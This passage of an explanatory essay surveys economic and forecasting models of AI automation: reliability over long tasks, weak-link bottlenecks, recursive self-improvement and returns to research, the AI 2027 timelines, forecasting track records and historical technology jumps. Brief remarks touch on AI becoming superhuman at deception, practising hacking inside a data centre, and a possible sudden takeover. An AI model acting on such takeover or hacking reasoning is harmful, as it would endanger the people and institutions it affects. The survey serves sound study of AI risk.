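The bell curve also makes the final rise more gradual. With s at 3, AI takes 3.8 years to go from 50% of tasks to 90%, and another 3.1 years to reach 99%. If tasks take equal time and AI is 100 times faster, the uplift goes from 2 to 9 in the first stretch and from 9 to 50 in the second. This growth is rapid but fairly even, because the few hardest tasks take years longer to automate. If difficulty were instead spread evenly from the easiest task to the hardest, AI would take over the same number of tasks each year until none remained, and the elevenfold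 jump in uplift, from 9 to 100, would come in the last tenth of the period.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds an economic model on the same idea. It measures a task's difficulty by how much computing a machine needs to do it. Adding two numbers takes one operation, while walking on uneven ground takes many. In the model, the maximum difficulty machines can handle grows exponentially. If human brains have finite computing power, there is a hardest human task, and machines will eventually be able to do it. Some tasks will always remain beyond machines if difficulty has no upper limit.

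Korinek and Suh's model reaches full automation within 20 years, within five years, or never, depending on how difficulty is distributed across tasks. The first two dates are assumptions, taken from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the "never" case, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2% a year, much as it has for a century. If automation is completed, growth eventually reaches 18% a year.

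Wages can collapse well before full automation, and in the five-year scenario they do so after about three years. At first, workers whose tasks are automated move to tasks that still need people, and wages hold up. Eventually there are too few of those tasks to occupy everyone, so some workers have to compete directly with machines, and pay drops to the cost of using a machine for the same work. With Korinek and Suh's starting amount of capital, this would happen when machines could do about 82% of tasks, though investment in more machines raises that percentage. In a fourth scenario, with a burst of automation followed by a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year.

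The same thing can happen within one occupation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones thinks that automating 75% of an occupation's tasks can raise wages, but that automating all of them lowers wages, as may happen to Uber drivers with self-driving cars.

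### Reliability over many steps

An AI that can do each step of a job may still fail at the whole job. If a job has 100 steps, all of which must be right, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

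*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) turns this into a formula for the longest job an AI can do. An AI that gets each step right with probability p can complete a job of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. For a 50% success rate, that means 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting errors to a tenth therefore makes the longest feasible job about ten times longer, even when scores on short tests have almost stopped rising.

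The move to full automation could be gradual. If an AI makes errors on 4% of steps and halves that rate every year, its chance of finishing a 100-step job without an error will rise over five years from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61%, 78% and then 88%. But a developer might add a checking stage that catches nine errors out of ten. If the error rate was 1% at that point, it would fall to 0.1% in a single release, and success at the whole job would go from 37% to 90%.

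The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout a job and that the AI never corrects its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but errors became more common as the task went on. Within 15 turns, even the best model had made an error in more than half of its runs.

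To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the more new errors it made. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not, and could also handle much longer tasks. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in one go, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. By the formula, error rates of 0.03% and 0.16% per step would be enough to explain that gap, and a short test would hardly detect the difference.

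The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, its horizon at 80% success should be about a third of its horizon at 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found shorter 80% horizons, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. A constant failure rate fits longer and more realistic tasks less well.

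Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these data can't establish that either. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, and an AI has a constant error rate on each. The long tasks it completes will mostly be easy ones, so when researchers pool the results, the AI will appear to become more reliable during a task. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same opening steps as part of a shorter task and one twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did those steps less accurately in the longer task. Multiplying step scores from short tests will therefore tend to overestimate how well a model does long jobs, unless it can correct its own mistakes.

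### Weak links in the economy

Economists have modeled how the same bottlenecks affect a whole economy. In their models, output depends on many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output. In an automating economy, these weak links are the tasks that still need people.

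Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, found that growth can stay constant as automation approaches 100%, if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year. When people's share of tasks falls from 10% to 5%, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task, and the same happens when it falls from 2% to 1%. Automated goods also become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so the human tasks keep most of their economic weight. Growth explodes only if people's share of tasks reaches zero, unless σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one or more. In that case, automating a large enough part of the economy can be sufficient.

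The American economy seems to have followed the steady path so far. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share shrank by roughly a third every 25 years, while income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. These estimates are rough, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

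They also asked what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti put the cognitive work that AI might take over at a third of the economy. If that work became infinitely productive, output would rise by a little under a fifth with their preferred σ of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives a gain of 19% for a later version of the exercise, in which AI replaces half of all inputs. Even if 95% of tasks became infinitely productive, output would rise to only about 3.6 times its old level.

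These results depend heavily on everything else staying the same. In the formula, displaced office workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, the gain from automating cognitive work would be nearer 50%, more than twice the formula's result but still far from an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated three futures. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people keep 3% of tasks forever, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth is almost identical in all three for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from decades of growth figures which future was coming. After those 75 years, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and sinks towards 0.5% a year if people keep their 3%. If all machines instead improve as fast as computers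 have, incomes in the simulation become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

No real economy will have infinite income, and the result mainly shows that nothing in the model limits output any longer. In practice, land, minerals and energy would limit growth once human labor no longer did. Korinek and Suh added a raw material in fixed supply to their model and found that it eventually stopped growth. Growth could therefore accelerate sharply at the final step and still reach a ceiling soon afterwards.

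### Whether the last tasks are the hardest

All of this depends on what the last tasks are like. Jones and Tonetti expect some work to need people for decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. They base their long tail of slow-to-automate tasks on a century of automation, during which machines took over the easier work first and repeatedly left some work for people.

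Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that this history is a poor guide because AI learns in a more general way than earlier machines. What an AI learns from one task increasingly helps with others, whereas a combine harvester can't be retrained to lay bricks. The post predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and that the economy will be growing at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The two forecasts differ mainly in the length of the tail. If general learning makes the hard tasks nearly as easy as the rest, s is small and the tail is short.

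Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once, so nobody can direct research at the bottleneck. Real companies would target the bottleneck, because automating the last tenth of a job can be worth far more to them than automating any earlier tenth. Coey also notes that the model leaves out AI speeding up AI research.

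The last part of automation can still be expensive, however large the reward. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much human labour a model can replace as developers spend more on adapting it to a task. For a simple task with two categories, a small model replaces 80% of the labour and a medium-sized one 91%. On a harder task with 500 categories, 1% more training initially replaces about 0.5% more labour, but only about 0.1% more at medium scale. A company paying these costs might sensibly keep a few people rather than automate fully.

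Those estimates are for one way of adapting a model to one narrow task. A more capable general model might do the remaining part without special training, and the company would then automate the whole task at once, after years when that wasn't worth the money. Rising costs near full automation are good evidence that a particular method will stall, but weaker evidence that the last tasks will take decades to automate.

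### New tasks and tasks that people keep

The set of tasks may also grow. Aghion and his co-authors mention a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of people's remaining tasks each year, while new tasks that only people can do add 1% to the total. The human share will settle at about 9%. If AI is 100 times faster than people at the rest, the uplift will stay near ten, without a final jump from full automation.

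For that to continue, the new tasks have to be ones AI can't do when they appear. Korinek and Suh doubt they will be, because they see new jobs as new combinations of old mental operations. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new job a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the reply and trying again, all of which people did long before. An AI that could already do each of those things could do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

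People may also choose to keep some work for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of them, wages can keep rising even after machines can do everything. Bayesian Investor replies that many of these tasks have little to do with economic growth. A society could insist on human judges and kindergarten teachers while its mines, factories and laboratories ran without human workers.

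Legal requirements can hold back growth if they cover work that the rest of production depends on. Suppose AI can do all of drug development 100 times faster than people, but the law reserves a tenth of the work for people. Development would then be only about nine times faster, and even much better AI could not make it more than ten times faster. If a government eager for faster progress then repealed the law, the speedup could jump to 100 times with no change in the AI.

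Weak links do not slow harm in the same way. A company needs every stage to work to make a drug, but someone who wants to do damage may need to break only one. Jones warns that weak links could delay the benefits of AI and bring its dangers forward. His example is an AI superhuman at software engineering, which a criminal could use to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. The AI could be used this way even if it could not do anyone's whole job.

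## Models of AI speeding up its own development

Most of the economic models above take the speed of AI progress as given. But AI companies now use AI in the research that produces better AI, so the speed of progress depends partly on how good AI already is. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, AI can go from doing a fifth of the work to doing all of it much sooner than its early progress would suggest, without a jump at any point.

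### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Much of the later work builds on *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), which estimated how long it would take for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate to rise from 20% to 100%. A task counts only if organisations could profitably adapt to the AI within a year and there were enough chips to replace everyone doing the task. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, also counts the thinking involved in manual jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak.

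Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", which is the amount of computing used to train the largest model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. He guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. Companies can close this gap by spending more, buying better chips or finding better methods. AI helps with all three by making the economy richer and doing research on chips and methods.

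| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple projection of human investment | 8 |
| Fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| The fuller model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many runs with different inputs | 3 |

The feedback loop cut the transition from twelve years to five, although effective compute grew smoothly throughout. The median across runs was shorter, at three years, partly because many runs had a smaller gap to cross and partly because in some of them AI research was easier to automate than other work. Davidson's own range, 0.3 to 20 years, was wider than the model's 0.8 to 12.5 because he also allowed for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the model left out.

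If AI research is easier to automate than other cognitive work, the transition will look shorter from outside the AI companies than from inside. By the time AI could automate 20% of all cognitive work, it would already be doing much of the research on AI, so progress would be fast from the start of the wider transition. Davidson's median estimate for the length of the transition in AI research tasks alone was 4.3 years. In an earlier summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a 25% chance that the wider transition would take less than a year, but only a 10% chance that the transition within AI research would be that short.

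In 2023, Davidson had to guess how much computing power each level of ability would require, and his model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Newer models use measurements of what AI can do and how much it speeds up researchers, and some give dates in 2027. Davidson's model also left out training data, which has since become one of the main subjects of dispute. It could not be used to predict when AI would become superhuman at deception, so its dates are only a rough guide to when AI would become dangerous.

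### When research pays for itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research but had no additional chips. A software intelligence explosion would occur if better software sped up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slowed it down, so that progress kept accelerating on the same hardware.

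The returns parameter, r, compares the two effects. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the next doubling of total research will take 12 months. The doubling after that requires twice as much work. If r is 1, the AI will by then be twice as efficient, so the second doubling will also take 12 months. If r is 2, efficiency will have doubled twice, and the AI will do twice the work at four times the speed, in 6 months. If r is 0.5, efficiency will be only 1.4 times as high, and the second doubling will take about 17 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

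| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of total research | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| Gain in efficiency after all four | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

If r stayed at 2, any number of doublings would fit into 24 months. But r would have to fall eventually, because software can't become infinitely efficient.

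The critical value of r is a sharp threshold, but r describes how hard the research is, not how capable AI is. While people did most of the work, r could be above one for years without an explosion, because better software does not produce more people. The loop would get stronger as AI took over more of the research. How suddenly that happens depends on the weak links discussed in the previous section.

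The pace also depends on how far r is above one. At 1.07, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last, and all the doublings together take about 21 times as long as the first. If the first takes a year, the explosion lasts about 21 years. If the first takes a month, it lasts less than two years. Eth and Davidson expect a fast start, because soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. A fast start could bring large gains even if r is below one and progress is slowing down. With r at 0.5 and a first doubling of one month, software would become almost six times more efficient within a year.

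To estimate r, researchers divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which they often measure by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson concluded that r was probably above 1, with a range of 1 to 4. Other central estimates run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. All these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research, and the easiest discoveries may have run out faster in some fields than in others.

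### Capability and efficiency

Models with a single r treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

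He therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In his model, an explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and enough chips to run AI equal to another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the company will have the equivalent of 2,000 researchers at most. Now suppose AI becomes infinitely efficient at 90% of the tasks but never learns the rest. All the people will move to the remaining 10%. If no task can make up for another, the company will do at most ten times as much research as the people could do without AI. With Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution, 0.61, the limit rises to about 370 times.

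The model has a separate returns parameter for each kind of progress:

efficiency returns = g(efficiency) / g(research effort)

capability returns = k × s × g(time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × g(research effort))

Here g is the yearly growth rate, s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from better software, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The parameter k measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, so a higher k means that very long tasks make up less of the work.

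AI's efficiency at a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and he took the spread of task lengths from the 96 tasks in METR's tests. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, and his estimate of capability returns is 3.45.

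Both central estimates are above one, but the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Capability alone improved fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on past data and on ranges he chose. The uncertain input that mattered most was the growth rate of efficiency. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

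The capability estimate is high, but I think it is less reliable than it looks, because it measures a task's difficulty only by its length.

Real research also includes short tasks that AI does badly, such as deciding which of two experiments is worth running.

In this model, the human share of AI research shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Progress can still explode, because better AI takes over the remaining tasks faster and faster. If the model is right, a sharp acceleration doesn't require full automation.

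### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model of this feedback loop to forecast when AI will reach three milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

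*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives median dates for the Automated Coder of January 2030 (Eli Lifland), November 2027 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and January 2029 (Brendan Halstead). For one of the methods used, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

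The forecasts moved sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

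| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line projection of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Projection of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since several depend on recent figures from Anthropic. The forecasters also got the February date by keeping only the runs of the original model that matched the new estimate. Such runs were rare and may have matched for the wrong reasons. The forecasters say they reached no strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

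The dates also depend on how quickly AI's judgment improves. Bodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in *AI Takeoff* with two kinds of research judgment. The first is predicting which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones. AI can practise this because running the large experiment shows whether the prediction was right. The second is judging whether an AI system with a better score is actually more useful, which is much harder to check.

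In the AI Futures model, research judgment improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin kept that rate for the first kind of judgment but used half a standard deviation for the second. An AI that starts level with the median human researcher would need about one such year to match the best one in a thousand at the faster rate, and about six at the slower rate. The change moved the model's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029. Bodkin's slower rate is an assumption, so the result mainly shows how much the date depends on a skill that nobody measures well.

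### Experiments, chips and training time

AI research requires experiments, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many at once. A company might have a million automated researchers with good ideas but too few chips to test most of them. Tadepalli's model omits this limit because it counts only the chips that run the automated researchers.

Training new models also takes time. If every training run took three months, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however fast its AI worked. Eth and Davidson accept that both limits would slow progress but doubt they would stop an intelligence explosion. Better methods have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could shorten them further.

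A company can't use the full gain from better methods both to shorten training and to improve the AI it trains, though. If better methods cut the compute needed for training to a quarter, the company could train an equally good AI in a quarter of the time, or use four times as much effective compute in the same time. It could also split the gain and use twice the effective compute in half the time. Progress could still accelerate, but more slowly than in a model of AI progress that leaves out training runs. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the results.

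More chips might also explain some of the recent acceleration. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power for experiments. In one model it cites, experimental computing at twice its usual trend would speed up progress by 24%, even if AI's contribution stayed the same. That part of the acceleration would fade if the supply of chips stopped growing so fast, so it isn't evidence for explosive progress on fixed hardware.

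### Skills that need practice in the world

Even if AI became superhuman at AI research, it might not quickly become superhuman at everything else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for practising most things. Programming is an exception, because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job, so learning more from each example would not help. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

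Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap. Automated researchers in a data centre would have no way to check whether a simulated negotiation or election resembled a real one. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers will buy a new product. He concludes that AI will have to acquire most skills through slow and expensive deployment across the economy, and that an AI improving itself in isolation would improve more on tests than at the skills they are meant to measure.

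The research group Forethought replies, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not prevent one. Forethought expects AI to match people at AI research first, then improve very quickly at that research inside a data centre, and later become expert in thousands of other fields by learning from data in each. The group therefore accepts much of Reed's point about the wider economy.

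In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that researchers can measure general learning ability without data from every occupation. They could test how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one purpose often work for others, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented to improve translation. In a study he helped to fund, better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly through filtering and creating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without knowing other fields.

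Patel's examples make it plausible that automated researchers could build a much better learner. That learner would still need something to learn from, so Reed could be right about when AI becomes good at running a company, even if Patel is right about research. Tadepalli similarly argues about the 2027 forecasts that faster AI research at Anthropic is evidence that AI may soon automate AI research, but not evidence that general superintelligence will quickly follow.

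The danger depends partly on which skills need this kind of practice. An AI can practise hacking without leaving a data centre, because the programs it would attack are text and an attempt either works or fails. It would have much less chance to practise persuading officials or commanding an army there. Reed's argument is therefore more reassuring about a sudden takeover of the whole economy than about a sudden rise in hacking ability.

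### How strong the loop is now

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI speeds up its own development would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

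If the loop works like the reactor described earlier, a loop at a tenth of the critical strength would make progress 11% faster than people could manage alone, and one at a fifth would make it 25% faster. A 1.7-fold speedup would imply a loop at about two fifths of the critical strength. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that METR's estimate and Naam's can't both be right unless much of the speedup has another cause. When Naam published in September 2026, one of his reasons was that no acceleration was visible. METR's later estimate weakens that reason, but his other reasons don't depend on it.

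Ege Erdil, who helped build Epoch AI's economic model of automation, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, while Kokotajlo expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Part of the gap may come from the different milestones, since AI could surpass researchers years before it could do everyone's job. But they also seem to disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development. Erdil was one of the researchers behind the chess estimate of 0.83, the only central estimate in Tadepalli's collection below one. With returns that low, progress would slow unless companies kept adding chips and people. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AI continuing to accelerate research over the next year, and a failure to do so would be evidence against it fairly soon. Rapid progress now would be compatible with Erdil's date if shortages of chips or data later slowed that progress.

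### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated the pace of progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. Todd also scored his own forecasts and found that in his two clear misses, he had predicted much slower progress than occurred.

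| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
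| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

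*AI 2027* was one of the few forecasts to predict faster progress overall than occurred, although its revenue figure was too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measures they could quantify had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%.

This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that rely on caution alone, but it is weak evidence for an explosion. Todd attributes many of his errors to a change of trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also misread the early scores, since on a steady trend a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who had extended the faster trend would have avoided both mistakes without assuming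 any feedback loop. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026.

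## How often past technologies jumped

The forecasts that Todd scored cover only 18 months of AI progress. The history of other technologies covers a much longer period, and AI Impacts spent several years searching it for sudden jumps ahead of existing trends.

### How the survey worked

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers wanted examples of jumps, so they looked where jumps seemed likely. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). They kept the cases they could find data for and left out measures that nobody cares about.

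For each new record, they estimated how fast the measure had been rising before, usually by assuming it rose by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. They then calculated how many years the gain would have taken at that rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed. In their example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

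The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress and called those of more than a hundred years' worth "large". Many of the older trends were noisy or had few data points, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. They called the jumps that passed this test "robust".

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were robust. Ten events caused those 14, since one invention can affect several measures at once.

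| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
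| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

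Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of this kind. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common. She expected the data to contain errors but would have been surprised if further checking added or removed more than three of the ten events.

In one case, the size of the jump depended heavily on the curve used to project past growth. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of steady percentage growth. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

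### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this type had an average of 4.6 jumps each, including less certain jumps, while the other 22 had 0.7. Some record-breakers were commercial or military disappointments. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, could fire 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, but its shells carried little explosive and it could not hit a target smaller than a city.

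Four of the ten events involved speed across the Atlantic, where a new machine could not compete until it had the range to cross. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour but could fly only hundreds of feet. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the passenger liners. Aeroplanes improved in both speed and range for the next 16 years, and the first to cross nonstop went about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who had followed both trends could have predicted a jump, even though there was no sign of one in the record of ocean crossings.

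Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had at least one fairly sharp change, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The superconductor record, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace made this observation quickly and thought someone should check it. If it is correct, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue.

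### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, explosives went from about half to about twice the power of TNT by weight, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. That was another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress, and at more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

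AI Impacts attributes the size of this jump mainly to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and much less to the chain reaction's critical point. The case therefore supports Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear chain reaction less than it might seem to.

Early nuclear weapons may have made no progress on the cost of explosives. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive energy from an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including the cost of developing and building the first nine bombs. These figures are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Grace (2015) adds in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that one plane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the equivalent load of ordinary bombs needed many planes and crews. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen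 more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

Grace suspects that progress is usually smoother on measures people care about, because people look harder for small improvements there. Another possible reason is that people start a project as soon as it is slightly worthwhile, so projects are rarely very worthwhile when they begin. She doubts that this explains the nuclear case. A few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible, so nobody had considered the project and turned it down. Once governments took the idea seriously, they were willing to spend a significant share of national income on it.

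### British output through the Industrial Revolution

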